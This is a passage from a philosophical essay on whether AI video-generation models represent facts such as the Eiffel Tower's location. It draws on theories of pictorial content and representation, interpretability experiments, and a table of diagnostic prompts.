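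If this is right, "it's only an association" is a weak criticism, because the learned weight that makes one item tend to bring up another also stores the fact. A critic who demands more than links between features is demanding more than language models have when they correctly answer where the bridge is, and perhaps more than brains have.

The reply has a gap, because the second unit in the idealised version corresponds to *being in* San Francisco, while the direction in the mixture is just *San Francisco*. A link from the bridge to the city doesn't specify a relation between them, any more than a link from "Paris" to the tower's shape does. The weight stores a location only if the feature at its far end concerns location, and whether it does must depend on how the rest of the network uses that feature. Beckmann and Queloz would probably agree, since they discuss a proposal that a feature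 represents something only if it helps to produce the relevant behaviour and the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success.

### What the sceptic must say is missing

Sceptics who call the link between "Paris" and the tower a mere association have to say what it lacks. The obvious candidate is a specified relation, such as location. A model that had learned where things are, and not just which things go together, would handle the tower and the beret differently, since a man can wear his beret to Tokyo but the tower should stay in Paris. A network in which "Paris" brings up both items in exactly the same way contains nothing that could account for this difference. The demand for a specified relation is fair, but an association could meet it if other parts of the network responded differently to the tower and the beret.

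Direction is a weak test if it means that recall should work both ways, from the city to the tower and from the tower to the city, because one-way recall is compatible with having the fact. The weight in the Golden Gate example runs only from the bridge to San Francisco, and language models often struggle to recall a fact they have learned when someone asks for it in reverse. Many people who would recognise Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso couldn't come up with the name themselves. The sceptic can reasonably ask for the asymmetry of the relation "is in". When the camera pulls back from the tower, it should reveal a city around it, but pulling back from the city should not reveal a larger tower.

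The model might also link the tower to something broader than Paris, such as France or old stone streets with cafés, with "Paris" merely the most common word for such scenes. *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, Li and Wu, 2024) mentions an error of this type, in which language models name Toronto as the capital of Canada because "Toronto" appears so often near "Canada". A video model that puts the tower in a Breton village has a similar problem, which a tester can look for by changing the prompt. But passing such a test wouldn't refute the sceptic, because an association can be very specific, as when an advertising jingle brings to mind exactly one brand of soap.

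The sceptic has a much stronger argument from use in inference, because Zhang, Li and Wu have shown that it separates two kinds of learning in practice. They made up countries and cities, so that no language model could have already learned the facts, and trained existing models further on two sets of texts. One set stated each fact outright, as in "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton", and the other conveyed it indirectly. In their illustration with real places, London is red, Paris is green, Rome is blue, and the capital of France is green. "France" appears with all three cities equally often, so a model has to connect the two mentions of green to learn anything about the capital.

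Models trained on either set answered nearly every direct question. But on questions that combined two facts, such as which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, a model with 8 billion parameters got 38.8% right after training on the plain statements and 92.5% after training on the indirect texts. A model with 70 billion parameters did no better with the plain statements. Models trained on the plain statements also gave the right city about the same probability after "is not" as after "is", which suggests that they had mostly learned which words go together. When the researchers reset the newly trained weights layer by layer, they found that the word pairings depended mainly on the middle layers, and the usable facts on the lowest third.

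Both kinds of learning consist of changed weights, so this experiment doesn't conflict with the account of facts as links. It shows that some links serve a single purpose, while the rest of the network can use others. The sceptic should then claim that the link from "Paris" to the tower makes the denoiser draw the tower and does nothing else. This claim about how the network works can be false, or partly true, since even the models trained on plain statements got 58.2% or less on four-way multiple choice, which is poor but, for the better ones, well above guessing.

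The sceptic's charge is a reasonable first guess about the denoiser. Captioned clips resemble the plain statements, because the word "Paris" and the tower appear together and the model rarely has to infer one from the other. But Zhang, Li and Wu used a small set of sentences, and they suggest that large-scale training may succeed because it presents the same fact in many ways. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) found that models' early progress in connecting words to their surroundings followed how often the two had occurred together, while their later progress did not. A denoiser that has trained on Paris from the river, from the air and in old newsreels might make a similar transition. The text encoder is more likely to represent the fact, because it has trained on guidebooks, novels and histories of engineering. A sceptic about the denoiser can accept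 that the encoder represents it.

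## Whether a picture can say where the tower is

Defenders and sceptics have both been reasoning from the clip to the model, which treats what the clip depicts and what the model represents as a single question. It isn't obvious that any clip has the content that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, though if one did, it might seem obvious that the model represents this too. That content is a proposition, and philosophers disagree about whether pictures express propositions at all. They mostly discuss still pictures, but their arguments apply equally well to a clip, which is a series of views.

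In a clip with no caption or sound, the camera might rise over grey zinc roofs until the Eiffel Tower appears behind them.

### Pictures as sentences with a gap

Gregory (2020), in *Pictures, propositions, and predicates*, argues that the basic content of such a picture is less than a proposition. His example is an 1890s photograph of a train at Duncannon, Pennsylvania. A lawyer could produce it in court to show that a train was near Duncannon at a certain time. Someone else could use it to show what things supposedly looked like near Macclesfield, England. A third person could use it just to show how things look from somewhere, with no particular place in mind. Gregory thinks the third use is the basic one, because we can understand it without knowing where the photographer stood. The other uses add a place and a time.

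He compares this with overhearing someone say "he is a boy" without knowing who "he" is. The listener has understood "_ is a boy", a sentence with a gap in it. A picture also has a gap, but what fills it is a viewpoint. Let V(p) mean "from viewpoint p, things are laid out like this", where "this" refers to what the clip shows. The clip alone expresses V( ), which is neither true nor false. There are different ways to complete it:

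V(p₀): things are like this from one particular viewpoint, p₀

∃p [p is in Paris and V(p)]: things are like this from somewhere in Paris

People call pictures accurate or inaccurate, which suggests that a picture can be true or false by itself. Gregory replies that this doesn't make pictures propositions, since the predicate "_ is red" is also accurate of some things and inaccurate of others, and it isn't a proposition.

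On this view, the rooftop clip doesn't express the fact that the tower is in Paris. It would fit many viewpoints in Paris, but it might also fit some elsewhere. Tianducheng, a housing development in Hangzhou, China, has Parisian-style apartment blocks around a replica of the tower about a third as tall as the original. A camera on a suitable roof there could record something very like our clip. Gregory also leaves open whether a picture's appearance is ever enough to make it a picture of one particular thing, so the clip's appearance may not determine whether it shows the Eiffel Tower or a copy.

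### What the word "Paris" adds

If the prompt "a street in Paris" works as a label for the clip, the two together express the proposition that things look like this from somewhere in Paris. This is true only if a tower of that shape stands in or near Paris. But the user supplied the city in this proposition, and the model supplied only the look of the scene.

This needn't count against the model. If a teacher asks which city the Eiffel Tower is in and a child says "Paris", that name alone is a complete answer, because the question supplies the rest. The clip could similarly answer the question "What does a street in Paris look like?" But a prompt is more like an order than a question. A painter who accepts a commission for "a street in Paris" and delivers one hasn't asserted that any street in Paris looks like that.

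### Grzankowski on negation

Grzankowski (2015), in *Pictures Have Propositional Content*, defends the opposite view, and his main argument concerns negation. His opponents Tim Crane and Mark Sainsbury had pointed out that we can negate a sentence but can't draw the negation of a picture. We can write "The tower is not in Lyon", but a picture of Lyon without the tower doesn't depict that, since the tower might be outside the frame. Grzankowski grants that pictures can't depict negative facts, and says that leaving unicorns out of a picture doesn't depict that there are no unicorns. But he denies that we can infer from this what kind of content pictures do have. A language with no word for fifteen can't express that there are fifteen coins on the table, yet its other sentences still express propositions.

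Grzankowski then uses negation to support his own view. Suppose someone holds up Jacques-Louis David's painting of Napoleon's coronation and says, "This is not how it was." The speaker is negating something, and negation applies to propositions. The words don't describe the coronation, so Grzankowski concludes that the picture supplied the proposition. An opponent could answer that "this" just refers to the picture's content, whatever kind of thing that is, and that the rest of the sentence ascribes a property to it. Grzankowski replies with a picture of a man jumping over a moving car. If someone looks at it and says "That's possible", they are calling a proposition possible, namely that the man jumps over the car.

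Gregory agrees that speakers express propositions in cases like these, but he thinks they do so by adding to the picture's incomplete content. In the first case, everyone knows that the speaker means the coronation, and this completes the content. The second speaker could mean that there might be a viewpoint from which things look like this. Gregory's account seems better, because it also explains how the same photograph can be used for both Duncannon and Macclesfield. Grzankowski could reply that the photograph expresses a more general proposition, such as that a train is on a track somewhere. But a proposition that general wouldn't specify which city the tower is in.

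Even if pictures have propositional content, we still need to know which propositions the rooftop clip expresses. Grzankowski suggests that a picture's content may be a long conjunction, and he is inclined to treat it as a set of possible worlds. The conjunction for our clip might include that a lattice tower stands behind grey roofs and that the sky is overcast. It would include that the tower is in Paris only if the clip is a picture of Paris in particular. If Gustave Eiffel had built his tower in Lyon, and Lyon had zinc roofs, the clip would look just as accurate, even though the tower would not be in Paris. So something other than the clip's appearance has to make it a picture of Paris.

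### What makes it a picture of Paris

Philosophers often distinguish how a picture presents its subject from which subject it refers to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Depiction* (2017) gives the example of two portraits of Tolstoy, one dark-haired and seated, the other grey-haired and standing. They present him differently but refer to the same man. Philosophers disagree about what fixes the reference. Newall (2011) explains in *Pictures and the Standard of Correctness* that Richard Wollheim and Robert Hopkins think the maker's intention determines what a picture is correctly seen as showing, while Dominic Lopes thinks the source of the picture's information does.

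On the first view, the shape behind the roofs might not depict the Eiffel Tower, even though everyone who watches the clip will recognise it. A user who types "a street in Paris" intends a picture of Paris, but nobody may have intended a picture of the tower. According to *Deepfakes and depiction* (2023), a deepfake depicts its subject only insofar as its creator intends it to. That is plausible when someone sets out to fake a video of a politician, but less so for a tower that nobody asked for. Masotti (2026), in *Depiction and synthetic images*, argues that AI-generated images are strong counterexamples to the intention view. He considers dropping the requirement of an intention, looking for a different kind of intention, and accepting that these images don't depict anything, but finds none of these options satisfactory.

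Lopes's view does better with the tower, because its shape in the clip comes, through training, from footage of the real one. In *Generative AI and Photographic Transparency*, Magnus (2024) makes a related comparison with photographs: a generated image can resemble something named in the prompt whatever the user believes about it. But the roofs come from footage of many streets, possibly including some in Tianducheng, so the source of the information doesn't identify a single place that the clip depicts.

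Perhaps each view explains part of what the clip depicts. The user's intention would make it a picture of Paris, and the origin of the training footage would make the shape a picture of the Eiffel Tower. The clip would then depict the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and Grzankowski could count the location fact as part of its content. This is probably the best case for saying that a clip can express the fact. But it doesn't require the model to have any state that relates the tower to the city, since the user's intention and the footage's origin are both outside the model.

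### The wrong bank of the Seine

The Eiffel Tower is on the left bank of the Seine, and the Grand Palais is on the right. Suppose a generated clip shows the tower on the same side of the river as the Grand Palais. Whether the clip is inaccurate depends on what we should compare it with.

The philosopher Gabriel Greenberg distinguishes a picture's content from its target. The content is the particular things the picture depicts and the properties and relations it depicts them as having. The target is the scene the picture is supposed to match, specified by a viewpoint and a time in the actual world or an imagined one. The picture is accurate if the things it depicts have those properties and relations in the target scene.

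Greenberg imagines an artist who saw a particular cube on a desk yesterday. Today the artist sits in a forest to draw the trees, but hallucinates yesterday's scene and draws that instead. The result might match, line for line, a drawing made in front of the desk. The two drawings would have the same content, but only the one made at the desk would be accurate, because its target is the desk scene and the other's target is the forest.

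The same applies to the clip with the tower on the wrong bank. The clip is inaccurate if a documentary maker asked for the view from a particular bridge, because the target is then a real scene. If a designer wanted a backdrop for a perfume advertisement, there is no real scene to match, so the clip isn't inaccurate. A prompt for Paris in general falls between these cases. Greenberg discusses encyclopaedia illustrations, such as a picture of an eagle that doesn't show any actual eagle at any actual moment. He takes the target to be a set of scenes in which the subject is as it normally is, and the picture is accurate if it fits at least one of them. By that standard, a clip of Paris could be accurate even if it showed a street that doesn't exist, but not if it put the tower on the wrong bank.

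The artist's intentions mainly determine a drawing's target, and the scene in front of the lens usually determines a photograph's. A generated clip has no lens, so the user's purpose seems the best candidate, but the model may have no information about that purpose. If training gives the model the function of matching real footage with the same caption, then every clip of Paris has a real target, but matching that footage isn't the same as matching the city, because footage captioned "Paris" probably includes feature films and cartoons.

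When the clip wrongly shows the tower and the Grand Palais on the same bank of the Seine, it still has the right city. On Gregory's account, the completed proposition "things look like this from somewhere in Paris" is false, because the two buildings don't appear on the same bank from anywhere in Paris. On Grzankowski's account, the clip's content is a long conjunction, and only the part about the bank has to be false. The tower's location in Paris could be another part, which is true.

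### The tower in Rome

If a user asks for the Eiffel Tower beside the Colosseum, the clip depicts the tower in Rome, but nobody has made a mistake. Gregory notes that we often look at paintings in galleries without taking them as claims that the scene exists or even could exist. Nothing in the frames marks the Rome clip as fiction or the Paris clip as a claim, so the difference has to come from how people use the clips.

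In *The politics of past and future*, Hyska uses Paul Grice's distinction between showing and telling to examine how people communicate with pictures and videos. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he shows her that John is dead, because the head is good evidence whether or not she trusts Herod. Someone who draws your brother's red hair only tells people about it, because they have to trust the person who drew it. Photographs and videos have traditionally allowed people to show things, since most viewers assumed that they were hard to fake or that professionals wouldn't fake them. Hyska argues that realistic generated media reduce our ability to show things this way.

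A user who posts the rooftop clip as "Paris this morning" is therefore making a claim, and one who posts the Rome clip as news is lying. The user makes the claim in both cases. The model generated both clips the same way, by responding to a prompt.

### What the model needs to generate the clip

A model could represent that the tower is in Paris and still generate a video of it in Rome, just as an illustrator who knows where the tower is can draw it anywhere. A painter can also believe that the tower isn't in Lyon, even if no painting can depict that. So even if Gregory is right that clips express less than complete propositions, a video model could still have an internal state whose content is a complete proposition.

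Conversely, a webcam on a Paris roof can stream accurate video of the tower. If Grzankowski is right, that video has propositional content, which may include the fact that the tower is in Paris. But nobody would conclude that the webcam represents that fact, because it would stream the roofs of Lyon just as accurately if someone moved it there.

Unlike a webcam, which only records light, a denoiser has to construct the scene, so it probably needs internal states for the tower and its position in the scene, like those that Kneifl and colleagues found for rolling balls. But these states only have to specify how things look from the camera's position, which is the incomplete content V( ). They could be the same if the roofs were in Tianducheng, and similar states would place the tower behind the Colosseum in another clip. To represent the fact that the tower is in Paris, the model would also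 need something that connects the tower with Paris itself, and generating the clip doesn't require that.

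## The view that the model's internal states decide

Many philosophers of cognitive science would say that we should have started by looking inside the network, since anything in the model that connects the tower with Paris would be there. On their view, a clip of a Paris street is evidence that the model represents the fact that the tower is in Paris only insofar as it reveals something about the internal states that produced it. Block's table machine could produce exactly the same clips as a real model and still not represent the fact.

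The theories behind this view, as Nicholas Shea describes them, explain what a system does in terms of internal entities that correlate with the world, or correspond to it in some other way the system can exploit, and that interact to perform a task. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder under many different conditions. An account based on muscles and nerves would be different for each route, but a state that stands for the feeder's location explains them all. In a video model, a state that stands for the tower's location would similarly have to explain clips set in the street, on the river and in the air.

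### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this approach into conditions that researchers can test. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

- the pattern carries information about the property (information)
- the system uses that information to perform its task (use)
- the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input (misrepresentation)

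Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim they are necessary and sufficient. Her examples are language models and properties such as whether a word is a noun, so applying the conditions to a denoiser and a city takes some work.

She measures information as mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the activations h reduces uncertainty about a property Z:

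I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand, and H(Z | h) is what remains once we know h. If Z is the tower's location, H(Z) is zero because the tower is always in Paris, and no network state can carry information about it. So we have to treat the fact as one value of a variable, such as the city where the landmark in the prompt stands. If prompts mention eight landmarks in eight different cities equally often, H(Z) is 3 bits, and a state that always lets us recover the city carries all 3. In practice, Harding would train a probe to predict the city from the activations and then check it on new inputs.

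This condition is very easy to meet. Each landmark stands in only one city, so a state that encodes only the tower's shape also carries all 3 bits about the city, and so does the word "Eiffel" in the prompt. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the general point that a system can have high mutual information with something without having any state that represents it. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age without any cognitive system being involved.

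The use condition requires an intervention, because a successful probe establishes only a correlation. Experimenters would remove the information about the city from the activations, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output gets worse in the way they expected. In Harding's example, a language model has to continue "the man with the children". If the experimenters erase the information about whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should waver between "is" and "are". If it switches to "was" and "were" instead, they have probably disturbed something else.

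If experimenters changed the activations that link the tower to Paris, the prompt "the Eiffel Tower from a nearby street" should still produce a normal tower, but the street could as easily have the brick terraces of Manchester as the limestone buildings of Paris. A blurred tower would suggest that they had damaged information about its shape. For the prompt "a street in Paris", the Parisian roofs should remain, but the tower should be missing or replaced by a landmark from another city. Experimenters can find which activations to change through causal tracing, a search for the activations on which an output depends.

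Harding distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. Suppose a language model wrongly rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and we suspect it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, we change the activations until probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving everything else alone. If the model then accepts the sentence, our suspicion was right.

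A video model might make a similar mistake with Blackpool Tower, an imitation of the Eiffel Tower on the English coast. Suppose the model surrounds Blackpool Tower with Parisian streets, and shifting its activations from Paris to Blackpool produces a seafront. The original activations then misrepresented the tower's city. If the model surrounds an obscure water tower with generic houses, it probably has no information about that tower's location, so there is no mistaken location to correct.

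For Harding, whether Parisian streets around Blackpool Tower are a mistake depends on a task that the researcher stipulates and a measure of how good each output is. If the measure is the denoiser's training error, which doesn't refer to geography, the streets are a mistake only because they don't match the footage captioned "Blackpool Tower". A researcher can instead stipulate that the task is to show geography accurately, but then the standard comes from the researcher.

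### How training could set a standard

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look for a standard of correctness in the system's history. For example, neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, respond to edges. Evolution kept these neurons because they carried information about edges, so detecting edges is their function, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge misrepresents the scene. Training a network is also a kind of selection, since it keeps the changes that reduce error. If a state in a video model survived training because it carried information about where landmarks are, carrying that information would be its function. The state would then be in error when it put Blackpool Tower in Paris, regardless of what any researcher had stipulated.

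It isn't clear that training a denoiser selects for states whose function is to represent where the tower is. One can say that a state linking "Paris" to the tower survived training because the tower is in Paris, so people filming there kept recording it, or because the state predicts which shapes appear in videos whose captions include "Paris". Both descriptions are true, but they give the state different functions.

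In a 2026 post summarising their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that a model that takes in pixels still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixels. They argue similarly in the paper that even an imaginary network trained on lifelong recordings of everything that millions of people saw, heard and did would not refer to things in the world merely because its data were so rich. They mention Phenaki, an early video generator, as a much simpler real system of roughly this kind.

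Their best case is a chatbot fine-tuned to give accurate answers. States survive fine-tuning because they help to produce true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world. They are more tentative about models trained only to predict. For those models, they find reference most plausible in tightly constrained domains such as board games, where tracking the pieces helps a model predict legal moves. The states that Kneifl and colleagues found for rolling balls somewhat resemble states that track pieces, but a state for the tower's location would not, because the location doesn't change.

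By this reasoning, the case for saying that a text encoder represents the tower's location is stronger than the case for saying that the denoiser does, if the encoder is a language model fine-tuned for accuracy. Developers could train a denoiser in a similar way by having human raters reject clips that put landmarks in the wrong city.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, objects that Coelho Mollo and Millière only describe how a state might connect with the world, and that another description doesn't supply the connection. But it seems wrong to expect a theory to supply it. We can use a description of how yeast works to predict whether a loaf will rise, even though the description doesn't make it rise. If their theory is right, the model's training supplies the connection.

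### Causal role, with or without success

Yetman thinks a condition about misrepresentation is unnecessary. On Yetman's account, a state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman proposes these conditions as jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether they are necessary. A map of Toronto meets them if its owner navigates with it, but not if she can only use it to soak up spilled milk. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the ink stock because the owner's behaviour has nothing to do with ink.

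Behaviour is robust if it survives small changes in the circumstances. Harding ties each representation to a particular task, whereas Yetman requires a representation to explain behaviour across a range of tasks, as the map helps its owner get from any point in Toronto to any other. Yetman's requirement is useful for assessing a video model. A state that only adds the tower to street scenes would not meet it. A state that also put the Seine below a camera at the top of the tower, both at dusk and in the rain, would be a much better candidate for representing the fact that the tower is in Paris.

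Yetman drops misrepresentation because success and failure depend on more than the representation. Someone who holds the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost even with a good map, and a driver who stays on the highways will do fine with a map that shows only the highways correctly. Yetman explicitly rejects tying representation to success, although Beckmann and Queloz attribute to both Yetman and Williams (2026) a stricter criterion, on which the system must exploit the state in a way that explains its success.

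The two versions give different answers about a model whose later layers reliably draw every landmark in the wrong city, so that the Eiffel Tower always appears in Lyon. If a representation has to explain success, the state behind this behaviour doesn't count as one. It could count under Yetman's conditions. But mutual information stays the same if we swap the names of the cities, so a state that consistently pairs the tower with Lyon carries as much information about the tower's city as one that pairs it with Paris. Yetman's conditions might therefore establish that a model has a state for the cities of landmarks, but not that it represents the Eiffel Tower as being in Paris. For that, we need to know which proposition the state expresses.

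### Combining the tower with the city

Chalmers's distinction between concepts and propositions implies that active states for the tower and the city aren't enough to represent the fact that the tower is in Paris. A network could have both states active for the prompt "the Eiffel Tower rising over Paris" and for "a model of Paris in the Eiffel Tower's gift shop". The first prompt describes the tower in the city, while the second describes a miniature of the city in the tower. If the network represents either arrangement, something else must specify which is inside the other. Researchers have begun to build probes that look for such combinations of concepts in language models.

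Even the right combination might not represent a fact. Chalmers points out that the same proposition can be the content of a goal as well as a belief, and Yetman's conditions apply only to states that are supposed to fit the world. An architect's plan and a surveyor's drawing of the same house can be identical. If both show a chimney that the house doesn't have, the surveyor made a mistake in drawing the house, and the builder made a mistake in following the plan.

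While a denoiser is generating a clip, an active state that combines the tower with Parisian roofs looks more like a plan for the clip than a representation of where the tower is. If the finished clip has no tower, the clip fails to match the plan. A prompt for the tower beside the Colosseum changes the plan.

To represent the location fact, the model would also need something like the surveyor's drawing. This would probably be in the weights, where Chalmers locates a network's dormant attitudes, and it would help shape many different plans. It should also survive the prompt about the Colosseum. Generating a clip doesn't change the weights, so it is trivial that the model should put the tower back in Paris for the next user. A more informative test is whether the information that the tower is normally in Paris remains available while the model is generating the Rome clip, for instance to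 fill the tower's usual site if the camera cuts to Paris.

### Which tower the states refer to

So far we have assumed that a state "for the tower" stands for the Eiffel Tower. It could instead stand for any tower of that shape, or only for the way the tower looks on film. Las Vegas has a replica next to a hotel called Paris Las Vegas. If the model's state covers both towers, it helps to express, at best, the proposition that there is a tower of this kind in Paris.

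As Beckmann and Queloz explain, a feature that responds whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up could be a feature for bridges or for famous landmarks. The researchers who found such a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet therefore also checked that its strongest activations occurred only for the Golden Gate Bridge, although it could still respond weakly to similar bridges. The same check on a video model would compare its responses to the Eiffel Towers in Paris and Las Vegas. Training rewards a denoiser for distinguishing them to some extent, since only the Las Vegas tower has casinos around it, but a close-up of the girders may show no difference between them.

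This check of the model's internal states can't show whether a state represents the Eiffel Tower or only its appearance, because almost everything that looks exactly like the tower on film is the tower. Philosophers disagree about whether what a state represents depends on anything outside the model.

Externalists say that what a model's internal state refers to depends partly on what shaped its training. In a thought experiment of the kind Hilary Putnam made famous in the 1970s, a distant planet has its own Paris and its own iron tower, and engineers there have trained a video model whose weights happen to match those of our model exactly. Externalists would say that our model's state refers to the Eiffel Tower and theirs to the tower on their planet, because those are the towers that shaped each model's training. On this view, if most of the relevant footage shows the original Eiffel Tower,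 the state refers to the original, and a model that responds in the same way to the Las Vegas replica misrepresents the replica as the original.

Externalists give little weight to the fact that the model has only ever received images. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that people also learn about quarks and ancient cities through long chains of books, diagrams and instruments. They accept, however, that these models differ from living things because they depend entirely on such chains.

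But an externalist who looks at how the network uses the state may attribute less content to it. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) says that the truth conditions of a monkey's call depend on the behaviour of the monkeys that respond to it. In a denoiser, the later layers respond to the state, and they only help to draw. They would do this equally well if the state stood for the replica or a painted backdrop, so perhaps its content is only that a shape like this belongs here.

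In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant defends the related view that language models represent a class of appropriate texts that their makers have constructed, rather than directly representing the world. The equivalent for a video model would be a class of appropriate clips. The model's state for Paris would then represent "clips captioned 'Paris' show this shape" rather than "the tower is in Paris". That content can be true or false, but it isn't about where the tower is.

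Believers in narrow content hold that a system's internal states alone determine what it represents, so our model and its twin on the other planet represent the same thing. One version of this view, conceptual role semantics, says that a state's content comes from its role among the system's other states. The role of the model's state for the tower would include links to its states for girders, zinc roofs, a river and the word "Paris". Together these give roughly the description "a tower of this shape in a place called 'Paris'", which the hotel in Las Vegas also fits. Adding the roofs and the river to the description excludes the hotel, but the other planet would still fit however much detail we added.

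Narrow content is enough to explain the clips, since what a network generates depends only on its weights, its inputs and the noise it starts from. It isn't enough to represent the location fact, which is about a particular tower and a particular city. Harding notes that anyone who wants conceptual role semantics to cover the world outside the model must add a separate account of reference or extend the roles beyond the model. So even on the view that internal states decide, internal states aren't sufficient. They determine whether the model has a state with the right role, and the origin of the training footage helps determine which tower that state is about.

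The model may also have no state that corresponds to either "Paris" or "the Eiffel Tower". Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that networks may divide up the world differently from us. A denoiser might have a single state for pale stone streets with an iron tower at the end, which it never separates into a city and a landmark. That state could carry information, affect the clip and go wrong, but it would have no separate parts for the city and the tower that could combine into the proposition that the tower is in the city.

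### Too easy or too demanding

One objection is that very simple devices meet these conditions. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also select the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller because those states guide successful behaviour. If that is enough for content, both video models and the controller have it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this, because they don't claim that content requires a mind or understanding, and Chalmers already says that a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature.

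A more serious version of the complaint is that Harding's three conditions are only as demanding as the property being tested. Suppose, as the sceptic does, that "Paris" activates the tower's shape and nothing more. The state carries information about which landmark goes with the city, removing the state makes the tower disappear, and a badly trained model could activate Tokyo Tower's shape instead. This association seems to satisfy all three conditions, as does one between Paris and berets. But that shows only that the model represents which things *go with* Paris. To test for location, the experimenters have to name it as the property and look for uses that depend on it.

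Others will find the appeal to history too demanding. If a corrupted disk happened by chance to contain the exact weights of MiniMax H3, the network would generate the same clips as the original. But no selection process produced those weights, so the function-based account implies that the network's states represent nothing. One reply is to base functions on the job we now use a model for, regardless of its history. The states of the network on the disk can then represent things, and the approach suits researchers who want to explain how a model performs its current tasks. It also makes what the states represent depend on what the user wants the clip for.

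Harding's own tests are hard to pass for a more practical reason. An intervention on one property should leave all the others unchanged, as measured by every plausible probe for them. Nobody can train every probe, so she suggests training several, controlling for the properties that matter most, and treating the evidence as a matter of degree. This may not be enough for the Eiffel Tower, which is both in Paris and typical of Paris. If those two properties always occur together in the training data, it may be impossible to change the information about one without changing the information about the other. Harding allows that in such cases it may be indeterminate which of the two a network represents. The best remedy she mentions is to run the experiment on inputs that have one property without the other, such as a beret in Tokyo or the small Statue of Liberty on its island in the Seine.

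## What changed prompts can reveal

Anyone who can type a prompt can apply Harding's remedy, even to a closed product, by choosing scenes in which what is typical of Paris differs from what is actually there. But it is hard to find prompts for which the rival explanations predict different clips.

The prompt "a street in Paris" can't distinguish between the explanations for why the tower appears. With guidance, a mere association between Paris and the tower can produce it nearly every time. The tower probably appears just as often if the text encoder or the denoiser holds the location fact, or if a prompt rewriter adds it to the text. Since every explanation predicts the tower, generating more clips from this prompt doesn't help to choose between them.

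### How much ten clips are worth

The likelihood ratio is the usual measure of how far evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Multiplying the prior odds of the first hypothesis by this ratio gives the updated odds. For the prompt "a street in Paris", both probabilities are close to 1, so the ratio is about 1 and the odds barely change.

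Suppose we find a harder prompt. A model that represents the location fact gets it right with probability 0.8, and a model with only an association gets it right with probability 0.3. (These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.) We generate ten clips and eight are right. If the trials are independent, the likelihood ratio is:

(0.8 / 0.3)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.7)² ≈ 209

This evidence is strong enough that someone who initially thought the association ten times as likely as the fact should now think the fact about 21 times as likely as the association.

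But ten clips are rarely ten independent trials. If we used only five prompts, ran each from two samples of starting noise, and found that the two clips from each prompt always agreed, then we have in effect four successes in five trials, and the ratio is (0.8 / 0.3)⁴ × (0.2 / 0.7), or about 14.

A shared cause can weaken the evidence even more. The rate of 0.3 might be an average over landmarks, with association succeeding 80% of the time for the two-sevenths that people film most and 10% of the time for the rest. If all ten clips are about one landmark and we don't know which group it belongs to, the ratio is about 3.5. But we know the Eiffel Tower is one of the most filmed landmarks in the world, so both hypotheses give a success rate of 0.8, and the ratio falls to 1. Clips of other buildings would help distinguish the hypotheses, but the ratio would stay at 1 however many clips of the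 tower we added.

### Prompts on which the explanations disagree

The table lists some prompts that should do better. Its predictions come from reasoning about the explanations, since no published benchmark appears to include this set. They assume that the prompt rewriter is off.

| Prompt | If there is only an association | If the model represents the location fact |
|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower from a nearby street, with no city named | Parisian streets if the link also runs from tower to city | Parisian streets |
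| The city where Victor Hugo is buried | The tower, if the encoder's vectors resemble those for "Paris" | The tower |
| Lyon, or "a French town" | No tower in Lyon, but perhaps one in the town | No tower in either |
| Paris in 1850 | The tower, unless period details crowd it out | The tower, unless the model also represents when it went up |
| Paris, after engineers have moved the tower to Rome | The tower | No tower |
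| The skyline from several known viewpoints | Right from popular viewpoints, unreliable from others | Consistent, if the model also represents the city's layout |
| Less famous buildings, with no city named | Some prompts about a building succeed and others fail | Prompts about one building mostly succeed or fail together |

A text encoder that is a language model could pass all of these tests by itself, so success doesn't show that the denoiser represents the fact. Some of the prompts have other problems.

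**The city around the tower.** If the prompt mentions only the tower and the video shows Parisian streets around it, an association could easily explain the result, because most clips that contain the tower are of Paris. A failure to show Paris would be more informative, because it would suggest a one-way link from the word "Paris" to the tower's shape. It would help to prompt for a shot that starts on the tower and turns to face the opposite direction, since people who film the tower seldom film what is behind them.

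These clips are hard to score because anyone who sees the tower will say that the clip is set in Paris, even if the streets look like Manchester. *ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark that checks whether multimodal language models use all the images in a question, excludes an older question for this reason. The question asks where a sightseeing place is, and either of its two photographs, one of the Eiffel Tower and one of the Arc de Triomphe, is enough to answer "Paris". The tester should therefore mask the tower before asking a person or a model to name the city.

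The closest published test to describing Paris without naming it is a prompt that Chen and colleagues used, "the US President's workplace". Sora generated the White House, while Qingying, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, generated a different palatial white building. Sora therefore did more than match the words "White House" to a shape. But this is one clip from each model, and a model could link the description to the right building without representing that the White House is in Washington.

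A result from image generation suggests that language may do much of the work in such cases. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Visual-CoG*, added a reasoning step in which a model rewrites the prompt before drawing it. The step is meant for prompts such as "the longest river in the world", which describe a thing without naming it. Given "the most famous tower in Paris", it would ideally name the Eiffel Tower. During training, they generated one image from the original prompt and one from the rewritten prompt, using the same random seed, and rewarded the step for the difference:

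reward = score(image from rewritten prompt) − score(image from original prompt)

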